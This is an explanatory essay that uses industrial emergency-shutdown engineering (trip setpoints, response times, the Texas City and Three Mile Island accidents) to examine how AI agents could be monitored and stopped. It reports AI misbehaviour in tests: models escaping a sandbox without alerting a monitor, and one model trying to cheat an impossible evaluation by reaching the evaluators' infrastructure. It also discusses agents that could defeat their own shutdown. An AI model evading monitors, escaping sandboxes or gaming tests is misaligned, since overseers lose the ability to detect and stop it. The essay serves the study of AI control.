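# Trip Conditions for AI Shutdown: What Industrial Emergency Shutdowns Show About Monitoring AI Agents

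## How an emergency shutdown decides to act

An emergency shutdown stops a machine or industrial process, or puts it in another safe state, when something has gone wrong. Refineries, chemical works, pipelines and nuclear reactors have them. Some shutdowns wait for a person to press a button. Many others happen automatically when a measurement crosses a limit that engineers set in advance, which engineers call a trip. Legislators have recently taken up the idea of emergency shutdowns for AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that their outputs become actions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) includes among their proposals an AI Kill Switch Act, which reached the US Congress in July 2026. Discussions of a kill switch tend to leave out how it would detect when to stop, although detection is most of what a refinery's shutdown mechanism does.

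### One vessel and one valve

Take a steel vessel in which a liquid feed reacts and gives off gas, and suppose the gas leaves through an outlet pipe. The vessel normally runs at 10 bar and can stand 20, and its engineers have chosen 15 bar as the pressure at which the feed must stop. (The figures are illustrative; the arrangement is ordinary.)

Now suppose the outlet blocks. Feed keeps coming in, gas cannot get out, and the pressure rises. A transmitter on the vessel wall converts the pressure into an electrical current. A logic solver, which may be a small dedicated computer or just a few relays, compares that current with the value for the 15 bar setpoint. When the reading passes the setpoint, the logic solver cuts the power to a small solenoid valve. The solenoid valve then releases the compressed air that was holding the feed valve open, and a spring closes the feed valve. Without fresh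 feed, the reaction runs down. If the engineers chose the setpoint well, the material already inside cannot add another 5 bar, and the vessel reaches its safe state, with the pressure settled below the level that would burst it.

An article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2015) lists the same three components for every safety function: a sensor, a logic solver and a final control element, which here is the feed valve. A plant usually has many such functions, perhaps one for high pressure in one vessel and another for low cooling flow in the next. Together they make up the plant's safety instrumented system.

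A fault in any of the three parts can defeat the trip. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises engineers to measure the dangerous quantity as directly as they can. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a reactor's stirrer is still mixing the contents might measure how fast its shaft turns, but the shaft can keep turning after its blades have come off. Measuring the torque on the shaft would reveal the loss. HSE also regards the final device as frequently the least reliable part of the trip. This is one reason the feed valve has a spring, which closes it if the power or air supply fails. A spring-closed valve is not enough for some reactions, which stop only if the shutdown injects a chemical inhibitor or keeps emergency cooling water running. The safe state then depends on pumps and electricity.

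### The defences around the trip

By the time the trip fires, two other defences have failed. The first is the normal control system, which continuously adjusts the feed to hold the pressure near 10 bar and which, according to HSE, exists primarily for economic reasons. The second is an alarm at perhaps 12 bar, which alerts an operator to find the cause and respond. If the trip fails too, a mechanical relief valve that needs no electronics opens at 18 bar and vents the gas to somewhere less dangerous. After that come the walls and dikes that contain a release, and then the plant's emergency response, which AIChE places last.

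Adding defences only helps if they fail for different reasons. Course slides from Purdue University therefore show the safety system with its own pressure transmitter and valve, separate from those used for normal control. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a fuller example from a draft annex to the process industry's main standard. Steam heats a polymer reactor, and a plastic column above the reactor would rupture under high pressure and release flammable vapour. If the cooling water fails, a control loop should cut the steam as the temperature rises. If the loop fails, an alarm for low cooling-water flow should prompt an operator to cut the steam. The analysts count the alarm as a separate defence only because it is wired to a different controller. A relief valve provides further protection if both defences fail.

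The analysts then suppose that the trouble starts in the steam control loop. They no longer count the loop as a defence, since it cannot protect the column once it has failed. To estimate how often the column would rupture, they multiply the chances that each remaining layer fails, which is valid only if the layers are independent. The existing layers already meet the company's risk criteria, but the analysts add an automatic trip anyway, because the reactor already has a pressure transmitter and the rest of the trip costs little. However, the same transmitter feeds a pressure alarm in the control system, so if it sticks, both the alarm and the trip fail.

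A trip, an alarm and a manual stop button can all lead to the same valve closing, but they differ in who or what detects the problem and acts on it. In a trip, equipment does both. With an alarm, equipment detects the problem and a person acts. Where the plant's safety depends on that action, HSE treats the operator, including the potential for human error, as part of the safety system. With a manual stop button, a person does both.

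Even a good stop button can go unused. In February 2026, at Davis station near Boston, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The "stop" button that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems also depends on a person to press it.

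Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set the rules for automatic safety equipment. IEC 61508 covers safety systems that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry. Other standards adapt its requirements to particular fields, including cars and railways, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists the vote on its successor as having closed on 13 November 2026. IEC 61511 is the version for process plants such as refineries and chemical works. It governs the safety instrumented system from sensor to final element, and from first concept to decommissioning.

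The introduction to IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the text of IEC 61511, recommends inherently safe design over any protective system where practical. For example, a reaction vessel strong enough for any pressure the reaction could produce needs no high-pressure trip. Where a trip is necessary, engineers have to derive it from an assessment of that plant's hazards, working back from what could go wrong to what they should measure.

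### The same parts around an AI agent

An AI model on its own produces only output, much of it text. In Perez's example, a model told to send an email produces a request, and no email goes out until an ordinary program, which holds the account password, carries out the request. The agent is the model and the program working together. Because the program is conventional software, someone can stop it by revoking its password, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes next.

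In an AI shutdown, a monitor takes the place of the sensor. The monitor is software, often a second AI model, that examines the agent's actions, its written reasoning or the activity inside the model for signs of danger. Suppose an agent is clearing out a company's old files. The monitor gives each command a danger score between 0 and 1 before the program runs it, and the company has chosen a setpoint of 0.9. A command to delete the backups scores 0.95, so the program blocks it and revokes the agent's credentials. Every part of the pressure trip has a counterpart here. However, the score is an estimate drawn from text, so it may be more like the stirrer's shaft speed than its torque.

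It is harder to find an equivalent of the safe state for AI agents. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a running agent, and halting it at any one of them leaves something still running or unfinished.

| Where the stop applies | What it ends | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions already on their way, which other software may still carry out |
| The program's links to tools and services | Use of that tool | A program that may retry, or reach the same end through another tool |
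| The server that runs the program | That copy of the program | The possibility of a restart elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The model's answers to requests | The program, with tool calls under way |
| The processors | Access to computing hardware | Chips already in use, since export controls govern who acquires them and not how they operate |
| The power supply | Everything on that supply | Effects on outside systems, and perhaps corrupted logs |

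Wherever the stop applies, it does not undo the messages the agent has sent, the payments it has made or the records it has changed. When a feed valve closes, operators know what material is in the vessel and can read its pressure off a dial. Whether a halted agent is in a safe state depends on what it had already started, which may take some time to find out.

The comparison between vessel and agent has support in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, where Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) analyse systems that contain AI using the same vocabulary of controller, actuator, sensor and controlled process. But they caution that traditional hazard analysis worked best where engineers could trace a failure to a broken component and most behaviour was deterministic. In the pressure vessel, the broken outlet caused the rise in pressure that the transmitter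 could measure. An AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard, so with an agent there may be no broken part to look for.

### What would have to be true

Perez calls a stop mechanism "trigger-contingent", meaning that it operates only after someone or something has detected a defined condition and issued a signal.

The case that accompanies this observation is the DuPont plant at La Porte, Texas, where a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, killed four workers in 2014. The example is slightly awkward because high-pressure alarms did sound. The staff attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with water in the pipework and did not realise that liquid methyl mercaptan was the cause. One of Perez's footnotes has a clearer example. In Glasgow in 2004, liquefied petroleum gas leaked from corroded buried pipework into a basement with no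 gas detection, and the building exploded without any alarm having sounded. A better shutoff valve would have made no difference there without a detector to trigger it.

Anyone who wants to rely on an emergency shutdown for AI agents is therefore committed to something like the following argument.

1. A stop acts only on a condition that someone or something detects.
2. The condition must appear early enough for the stop to prevent the harm.
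3. AI agents show such conditions for the hazards that matter.
4. The detector and the stop work when needed, even if the agent could interfere with them.
5. False trips are rare enough, or cheap enough, for the system to stay switched on.
6. Where people must respond, they can.

If all six hold, a shutdown offers real protection. They may hold for one hazard and fail for another, just as a pressure transmitter is useless against a corroded pipe, so no single verdict on AI shutdown is likely to cover every hazard.

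One objection to Premise 1 is that some stops fire although nobody has detected any danger. The feed valve closes when the power fails, and some researchers have proposed AI chips that would stop working unless an authority periodically renewed a licence key. These devices still act on a condition, which is a missing signal. But a missing signal indicates danger only if someone withholds it because of danger, so a licence that an official renewed every month without checking for danger would protect against very little.

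Premise 1 leaves out many safety measures that work without detection, such as giving a vessel thicker walls or never giving a company's agent permission to touch the backups. If the argument fails, that weakens the case for relying on shutdowns, but other ways of making agents safe are unaffected.

Premise 2 concerns speed. Suppose the vessel would burst thirty seconds after its outlet becomes blocked, an interval that engineers call the process safety time. A feed valve that takes forty seconds to close would be too slow to prevent the burst, no matter how accurate the transmitter is.

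The argument depends most on premise 3, because if it fails, none of the later premises can make up for it. A monitor could be reliable, tamper-proof and free of false trips and still measure the wrong thing. Physics guarantees that pressure in the vessel rises before the steel gives way, but nobody has a comparable guarantee that an agent will produce something a monitor can measure before it causes harm.

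The difficulty in Premise 4 is that a capable enough agent could model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Engineers have already met deliberate interference with a trip. In 2017 investigators found malware, later known as Triton, that was designed to reprogram the safety controllers in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Perez notes that it was discovered only because it shut the plant down by accident. That interference came from human attackers, not from the chemicals, but with an AI agent it would come from the process the trip is supposed to guard.

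The last two premises are about the people around the system. A plant manager who has lost several days of production to false trips has a motive to bypass the trip, which removes its protection. Premise 6 applies only where the design leaves something to a person, but most designs do. HSE advises that a trip should not normally reset itself, so even after a fully automatic shutdown, someone has to work out what happened and decide whether to start again. Premise 6 failed at La Porte, even though the alarms sounded.

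## Warning signs that can be measured in time

Premises 2 and 3 both depend on a warning that arrives before the harm does. Perez discusses such warnings under the name "epistemic triggers", meaning the evidence that justifies a stop. Process engineers have a narrower idea, the precursor, which is a measurable change that comes before a harmful event and reliably signals that it is developing. Plenty of things happen before an accident, and most of them would make terrible trip conditions. A usable precursor has to pass four tests:

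1. It has a causal link to the hazard.
2. An instrument can measure it.
3. It appears early enough for the shutdown to finish its work.
4. It looks different from normal operation.

The pressure in a vessel with a blocked outlet passes all four tests. Trapped gas raises the pressure until it bursts the steel. The rise takes a while, and an ordinary transmitter can measure it. If the vessel normally runs near 10 bar, a reading of 15 has no harmless explanation. According to Vestal and Falin in *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications*, most industrial detection works this way, with an instrument sensing that a measured quantity has left its normal range. A crack growing inside the vessel wall is a worse candidate. It is linked to a burst just as directly, but plants do not usually have an instrument that can follow it while the vessel is running.

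A precursor is different from a root cause. An investigator would want to know whether the outlet blocked because somebody skipped a cleaning, but a trip that responded only to blocked outlets would miss a feed valve stuck open or a fire outside heating the vessel. A trip based on high pressure would respond to all three, because each does its damage by raising the pressure. It would not respond if corrosion had thinned the wall so much that the vessel burst at its usual 10 bar.

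General risk indicators also can't serve as trip conditions, because they show that an accident has become more likely, not that one has begun. In 1996 the oil company Amoco reviewed 15 years of data and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal operation, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), which investigates an explosion during a startup at the Texas City refinery. That finding is a good reason to add staff during startups, but a trip based on it would stop the plant from ever starting. Some indicators are also misleading. Managers at Texas City took the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety, and the Board concluded that this gave them a false picture of how well the refinery controlled its processes.

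Detecting the harm itself is too late to prevent it. A microphone that detected a vessel bursting could close the feed valve promptly, but that wouldn't protect anyone standing nearby. One failure can, however, be the precursor of the next. A gas leak is a failure that the pipe's designers wanted to prevent, but it also comes before an explosion, so a gas detector can still trigger a useful shutdown after the pipe has failed.

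### Counting the seconds

The third test has an exact form. IEC 61508 counts the process safety time from the initiating failure, not from the moment the trip fires, and EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of equipment users, has a note attached to it: the safety system should be fast enough even under worst-case conditions. Everything that happens before the process is safe has to fit inside that time, with a margin:

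**time to reach the setpoint + sensor delay + logic delay + time for the final device to act + time for the process to respond < process safety time**

Take the vessel again, with its process safety time of 30 seconds. The pressure climbs steadily from 10 bar to 20, so it gains a third of a bar each second. The transmitter lags by 1 second, the logic solver takes half a second and the feed valve needs 4.5 seconds to close. The reaction then takes 3 more seconds to run down, adding another half a bar. (All these figures are illustrative. They also assume that the pressure keeps climbing at the full rate until the valve is completely shut, which is slightly pessimistic.)

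| Seconds after the blockage | What happens | Pressure (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The outlet blocks | 10 |
| 15 | The pressure reaches the setpoint | 15 |
| 16 | The transmitter's signal reaches the setpoint | 15.3 |
| 16.5 | The logic solver cuts the power to the solenoid valve | 15.5 |
| 21 | The feed valve is shut | 17 |
| 24 | The reaction has run down | 17.5 |
| 30 | Without a trip, the vessel would burst | 20 |

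The trip succeeds with 6 seconds in hand, and the pressure peaks below the 18 bar at which the relief valve would open.

The process took 15 of the 30 seconds to reach the trip point. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) counts process safety time from the trip point, because the moment of the initiating failure may be impossible to pin down. (A SIF, or safety instrumented function, is a single trip.) The *Revamps 2025 Issue* of the refining magazine PTQ (2025) counts process safety time from the failure and uses a separate name, "available SIF response time", for the interval that starts at the trip point. Either convention is fine as long as nobody mixes them. An engineer who compared a 20-second response with the 30-second process safety time might think there were 10 seconds to spare, but the response would begin at 15 seconds and end at 35, five seconds after the burst.

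A common rule of thumb is that the sensor, logic and final device should together use less than half of the time between the trip point and the harm. The vessel's trip meets this rule because it uses 6 of the 15 seconds. Dearden calls the rule somewhat arbitrary. The margin is needed mostly because equipment slows with age. Valves stick as deposits build up on them and sensors respond more slowly, so a trip that was fast enough when installed may be too slow ten years later. Dearden suggests that engineers estimate how much each part will slow before its replacement or overhaul, then check the total response time at the end of that period. Where nobody has better data, the suggested allowances run from 0.5% a year for electrical parts to 7% a year, compounded, for equipment exposed to fouling.

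At 7% a year, a valve's closing time doubles in a decade. The vessel's feed valve would then take 9 seconds to close instead of 4.5. If the transmitter also reads half a bar low, the trip fires at a true pressure of 15.5 bar, adding another second and a half. The reaction would then finish running down at exactly 30 seconds, with the pressure at 19.5 bar. The relief valve should have opened by then, but the trip on its own would have no time to spare. Nothing has broken, and the valve would pass a test that checked only whether it closes.

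### From a safety limit back to a setpoint

The example took the 15 bar setpoint as given. Engineers calculate such a setpoint by starting with the value that the process must never reach, then subtracting how far the variable will keep rising after the trip fires and the instrument's possible error.

With a new valve, the pressure rises by 2.5 bar after the trip condition is met. Subtracting that rise and 0.5 bar of instrument error from 20 bar gives a highest defensible setpoint of 17 bar. With the ten-year-old valve, the pressure rises by 4 bar, so the highest defensible setpoint falls to 15.5 bar. The engineers chose 15 bar, which leaves a margin of 0.5 bar. A setpoint of 11 bar would have left far more margin, but ordinary fluctuations would then stop the plant unnecessarily.

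Nuclear regulators have set out this reasoning in detail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires automatic action to be set to correct an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a standard method for meeting this requirement. The analytical limit, the value at which accident calculations assume protective action begins, is below the safety limit. The setpoint, the value at which the action is set to start, is lower still. The gap between the setpoint and the analytical limit must cover the instrument's random errors with 95% probability at a 95% confidence level, which roughly means that engineers must be 95% sure the gap covers at least 95% of those errors.

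The safety analysis for the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor design, is published by the NRC and includes a worked example. One of the reactor's trips fires when detectors count too many neutrons, a sign that the reactor is producing too much power. The nominal setpoint is 109% of rated power. The analysis then lists what could make the reading wrong.

| Source of error | Size (% of rated power) |
|---|---|
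| Measuring the reactor's true power, against which staff calibrate the detectors | 2.0 |
| Changes in how power is spread across the core | 7.8 |
| Permitted mismatch between detector and calibration | 2.0 |
| Drift of the instrument and setpoint | 0.84 |
| Temperature effects on the instrument | 0.48 |

These errors add up to about 13%. But independent errors are unlikely to all be at their worst in the same direction at once, so the engineers square each one, add the squares and take the square root, which gives 8.4%. A trip set at 109% might therefore not fire until the true power reaches 117.4%, and the accident calculations assume it fires at 118%.

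Almost all of the 8.4% comes from a single line of the table. The detectors sit outside the core and estimate its power from the neutrons that reach them, so if power shifts from one part of the core to another, the reading changes even if the total stays the same. Perfect electronics, with no drift or temperature effects, would reduce the combined error by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The setpoint has to be conservative mainly because the measurement is indirect.

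Engineers calculate the rise during the delay, which this table does not list, by simulating each accident. For this trip they assume that 0.9 seconds pass between the power reaching 118% and the control rods starting to fall. The rods then take up to 2.47 seconds to drop through about 85% of their travel. Engineers have to show in the simulation that the fuel stays within its limits throughout, although power may keep rising for part of that time.

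Earlier practice was looser. ISA (2000), a professional society for automation engineers, described old reactor setpoints that were equal to the limit they protected, with no apparent allowance for error. Others were so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried them beyond it, so the trip could never fire.

Even the allowance for drift takes some judgement. Suppose a manufacturer quotes drift of 0.25% every six months and the plant calibrates the transmitter every two years. Adding the drift from the four periods gives 1%, while taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.5%. The NRC's staff and the industry have discussed which method to use. The smaller figure makes sense if drift in one period is independent of drift in the next, but a transmitter that drifts steadily in one direction needs the larger one.

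### When the instrument measures something else

A setpoint calculation assumes that the measured variable and the hazard move together. Designers sometimes choose a variable less closely tied to the hazard because it can trigger a shutdown sooner. If the AP1000's coolant pumps lose power, the reactor can trip on low coolant flow, with an assumed delay of 1.45 seconds, or on low pump speed, with a delay of 0.767 seconds. The pump-speed trip is faster, but the flow is what cools the fuel, and the design keeps both trips. In two well-known accidents, the reading stopped tracking the hazard and no one noticed.

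On 28 March 1979, a fault stopped the supply of feedwater at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor tripped within seconds, as it should have. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, so the safe state also required keeping the core covered with water. Water was escaping through a relief valve that had opened to let off pressure and then stuck open.

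The control room had a lamp for that valve, which the plant had installed after the valve stuck open a year earlier. The lamp showed only that the control system had sent a command to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators thought the valve was shut, and water kept escaping for more than two hours.

They also had a reading that seemed to show plenty of water. The relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit, and operators normally used the water level in this tank to judge how much coolant was in the circuit. That works as long as the rest of the circuit is full of liquid. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor was losing coolant. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators cut them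 back because they feared overfilling the system, and about half of the core melted.

The lamp correctly showed a command and the level gauge correctly showed the height of water in a tank, but people used them as evidence about a valve's position and the coolant around the fuel. The level gauge is the more worrying case because it had been a good guide every day until the accident changed how the tank's level related to that coolant. To pass the first test, a causal link must therefore hold during an accident as well as in normal operation. Pressure and temperature together were a better precursor. Water at a given pressure boils at a known temperature, so the two readings would have shown that water was boiling, but the operators had never been specifically trained on the dangers of that condition.

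In the AP1000 analysis, opening the discharge valves of the emergency heat exchanger trips the reactor, and the trip measures the valves' position.

Texas City was almost the reverse, because the instrument was supposed to measure the right quantity. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower, which separates a hydrocarbon mixture into light and heavy parts. The level control valve, which should have let liquid out at the bottom, was closed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that operators pumped liquid in for more than three hours without removing any.

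The tower's level transmitter covered a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet, so once the liquid rose past that height, even an accurate transmitter could have shown only that the level was at least 9 feet. Instead, its reading fell as the tower filled.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level that reading implied (feet) | Actual level (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5:00 a.m. | 99% | 8.95 | 13.3 |
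| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 | 158 |

At 1:14 p.m. liquid flowed out of the top of the tower into the overhead piping. The pressure jumped to 63 pounds per square inch, and all three relief valves, set at 40 to 42, opened. The valves worked as designed, but they sent the liquid to a drum and vent stack that could hold about 22,800 gallons, far less than the roughly 154,800 in the full tower. The drum overfilled, flammable liquid came out of the top of the stack, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded just after 1:20 p.m. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

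An accurate level reading at 11:50 would have shown 98 feet, 84 minutes before the relief valves opened. That was enough time to act, and much longer than a reactor trip takes. But the tower had no automatic device that acted on a high level, and its only level instruments were near the bottom. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., when the transmitter read 72%. A second alarm, triggered by an independent switch, should have sounded at 7.9 feet but did not.

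The second alarm probably would not have changed much, because the level alarms did poorly on the fourth test. Most startups of this unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower, and neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, had investigated them. That night the operator kept filling until the transmitter read 99%. An alarm set at about 8 feet could not distinguish a tower heading for disaster from an ordinary startup, but an instrument that measured levels much further up the tower could have.

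An imbalance between the flows into and out of a tower is also an early warning sign, and detecting it requires no level instrument. If liquid keeps going in and none comes out, the tower is filling. The Board found that the control board display did not give operators adequate information about this imbalance.

Operators had already reported that the level transmitter was inaccurate and that the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to see through. Supervisors put off repairing the transmitter because the maintenance schedule left too little time. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking critical alarms because the unit was starting up. When the pressure jumped, the board operator noticed that the alarm on the overflow drum had not sounded, so the operator mistakenly kept treating the trouble as leftover gas in the tower.

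### No precursor, or no detector

Texas City had bad instruments, but the Grovepark Mills plastics factory in Glasgow had no instrument to detect the petroleum gas leaking into its basement. The gas exploded in 2004, killing nine people.

The people in the building had no warning, and nobody had installed anything to measure the gas in the basement. Yet the gas passes the four tests fairly well. It fueled the explosion, so the causal link is direct. Ordinary detectors can measure it. A basement normally contains none, so its presence would have stood out. Petroleum gas has to make up roughly 2% of the air before it can ignite, and detectors respond to a fraction of that. How much warning a detector would have given depends on where it was and how fast the gas built up, but there was some interval in which a trip could have closed the supply and an alarm could have cleared the building.

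The corrosion in the buried pipe began long before the leak, and an inspector who dug up the pipe could have found it. Finding it would have been a reason to replace the pipe, but corrosion would have made a poor trip condition because it can go on for years and does not show when gas will start to escape.

In hindsight, an investigator can find something that changed before any accident, but that doesn't show that a sensor measuring it would have prevented the accident. The level in the Texas City tower was high before the explosion, but also before many startups in which nothing exploded. So anyone who blames a missing detector needs to explain what it would have measured, how early it would have responded and how often it would have responded on ordinary days. These questions have better answers for Grovepark Mills than for most accidents.

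Some hazards give no warning that a trip can measure in time. In one of the accidents analysed for the AP1000, pressure inside the reactor throws a control rod out of the core. The trips that the NRC document lists for this accident respond to high power and to a fast rise in power, which appear only after the rod is out. None of them measures weakness in the housing that held the rod in place. Power can surge and peak before the other rods have finished falling, and the fuel limits the first surge because it absorbs more neutrons as it heats up. The trip still matters because it shuts the reactor down afterwards. But a faster neutron detector would not give a warning before the rod came out, whereas in Glasgow a gas detector and an automatic valve might have been enough.

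## What can be measured about an AI agent

Premise 3 assumes that AI agents give warnings as measurable as the gas in the Glasgow basement. Researchers discuss this as monitorability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the typical monitor is another advanced agent.

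A company could measure at least six things about an agent: its commands, its network connections, the computing power and money it uses, the order of its steps, the reasoning it writes down, and the activity inside the model. Each measurement has to pass the four tests of a precursor. Unlike with a pressure gauge, the company also has to ask whether the agent being measured can change the reading.

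Timing is easier for agents than for industrial plants in one respect. Gas keeps collecting in a blocked vessel while the logic solver runs, but the program that carries out an agent's commands can hold each one until the monitor has finished checking it, even if that takes a minute. A warning one step ahead is then early enough, as long as the monitor detects the dangerous step. The advantage disappears if the company lets the agent keep running and examines the records later.

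### Commands, connections and bills

For the agent that was clearing out a company's old files, the most direct thing to measure is its commands, since a command to delete the backups is what would destroy them. The program that carries out the commands can record each one exactly, so this reading is more like the stirrer's torque than its shaft speed. But the warning lasts only until the command runs. Harmful commands also look like normal work, because this agent deletes files all night, and a command that is right for one folder may be disastrous for the next. To tell them apart, the monitor needs to know what the folder holds, which the command doesn't show.

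The agent also chooses its commands, so it has some influence over what a monitor detects. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this influence. AISI researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor examined the models' actions but not their reasoning. The figures here come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. The newest model in the tests, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

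The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the model was following instructions. Each undetected escape is still a failure on demand, but the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. That fits the fourth test. A plan that takes many unusual commands is hard to pass off as ordinary work, though a short plan may be easier to disguise.

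Network traffic is a better candidate, mostly because a company can record it on equipment the agent doesn't control. It could show data leaving the company, or an agent trying to connect to systems outside its task. The attempt to connect comes before any data moves, so a trip can act on the attempt. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

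Whether such traffic stands out depends on what the company normally lets the agent do. If the file-clearing agent needs to reach only two addresses, a connection to a third is as suspicious as petroleum gas in a basement. If it can reach the whole internet, almost any connection could be part of the job. AISI had this problem in July 2026, when it gave agents internet access for a test of their hacking ability and in a few runs they acted against real systems. Attacks were normal in that test because attacking was the assignment. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists what changed afterwards, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring in real time. The tighter limits help the monitoring, because a company can narrow an agent's normal work until a dangerous step looks odd. Engineers can't do the same with a reaction,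 since they can't change what it does when it is running well.

A service that checks passwords or access keys can record an agent's attempts to use them. There are very few innocent explanations for an agent logging in with a key nobody gave it. Some security teams also plant decoy keys, because no legitimate job would ever use one. Login records can't show whether an agent did harm after logging in with its own key.

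Computing use and spending most resemble industrial readings. The cloud provider meters both on its own equipment, and the totals build up gradually, as pressure does. Suppose that clearing the old files normally costs $5 a night. A bill of $50 by midnight suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop or has started work nobody asked for, such as running more copies of itself, and a trip at $50 might stop it with hours to spare. But emailing the customer list to a stranger would add perhaps a cent to the bill. The causal link is therefore good for hazards that consist of using too much computing or money, and almost nonexistent for other hazards. Even a runaway bill can be hard to recognise, because a difficult task may cost ten times as much as an easy one without anything being wrong.

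### Harmless steps that add up

Some harms come from a series of commands, none of which is bad on its own. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to summarise customer feedback and share the result with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves what it needs in a working file and sends the summary, along with the raw customer data, through an outside email service. A monitor that judged each step separately would probably have allowed all of them, even though together they leaked customers' details.

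The monitor that Dhodapkar and Pishori built keeps a record of the whole task. After each step it updates three entries: the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two entries can rise but never fall, since later steps don't change what the agent has already read or used. Twelve fixed rules convert the record into one of five risk levels, from lowest to highest: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that has only read sensitive data is at the mild level. If it then sends something irreversible over the network, such as an email, the rules move it to violated, and it stays there because the action can't be undone.

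To turn this account into a forecast, Dhodapkar and Pishori took 285 recorded runs and counted how often an agent at each level moved to each of the others on its next step. From mild, agents stayed at mild 74% of the time, moved to elevated 13% of the time and jumped straight to violated 13% of the time. From elevated, the chance of moving to violated was 7%. If the next move depends only on the present level, an assumption that makes this a Markov chain, anyone can work out the risk over several steps. The chance that an agent at mild reaches violated within one step is 13%. Within two steps it is:

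**0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) = 0.235**

The first term covers agents that violate at once, the next covers those that stay at mild and then violate, and the last covers those that go through elevated. The chance of a violation rises to 46.3% over five steps. A statistical test in the paper confirmed that the assumption isn't strictly true, but a version that also used the previous level detected no more violations.

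That average hides large differences between types of task. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration and debugging the chance stayed below 5% from every level. The monitor therefore uses separate figures for each type of task and intervenes when the forecast passes a threshold, the setpoint. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on 72 held-out runs, 38 of which contained a violation, and compared it with a keyword filter and a language model acting as judge.

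| Monitor | Violations detected (of 38) | Safe runs wrongly flagged (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 17 | 19 |
| Language model judging each step alone | 20 | 13 |
| Language model that also had the three latest actions | 22 | 16 |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor | 36 | 4 |

Their monitor detected 94.7% of the violations an average of 3.7 steps in advance, with most warnings coming two to seven steps ahead. Its false-positive rate of 11.8% could be expensive for a company with many agents. Each check takes less than a microsecond, while the language model takes more than half a second.

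These results are good, but much of the monitor's accuracy may come from being given the type of task. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 did. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, without observing the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), about the same as the monitor. The monitor's remaining contribution is to pick a moment within the run, which in a communication task may amount to predicting that an agent instructed to send an email will soon do so.

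The definition of a violation adds to this doubt. Under the rules, an agent commits a violation if it reads sensitive data and then uses the email tool, regardless of the email's content. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that an agent that removed every personal detail would still count as a violator. Moreover, the same rules label the violations and feed the monitor, so the monitor was tested against later results from those rules, not against evidence of actual harm.

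The experiment's design also limits how far its results generalize. All 40 tasks took place in a simulated environment. Nearly all the runs used one model, Claude Sonnet, and only 19 used another, from the same company. The data was split by run rather than by task, so the monitor's training data probably included most of the test tasks. The agents leaked data by doing ordinary jobs carelessly, so the experiment doesn't show how well the monitor would work against an agent that was trying to evade it. The paper's most alarming result, that every unsupervised agent eventually violates safety, follows from the assumptions that risk can only build up and tasks never end.

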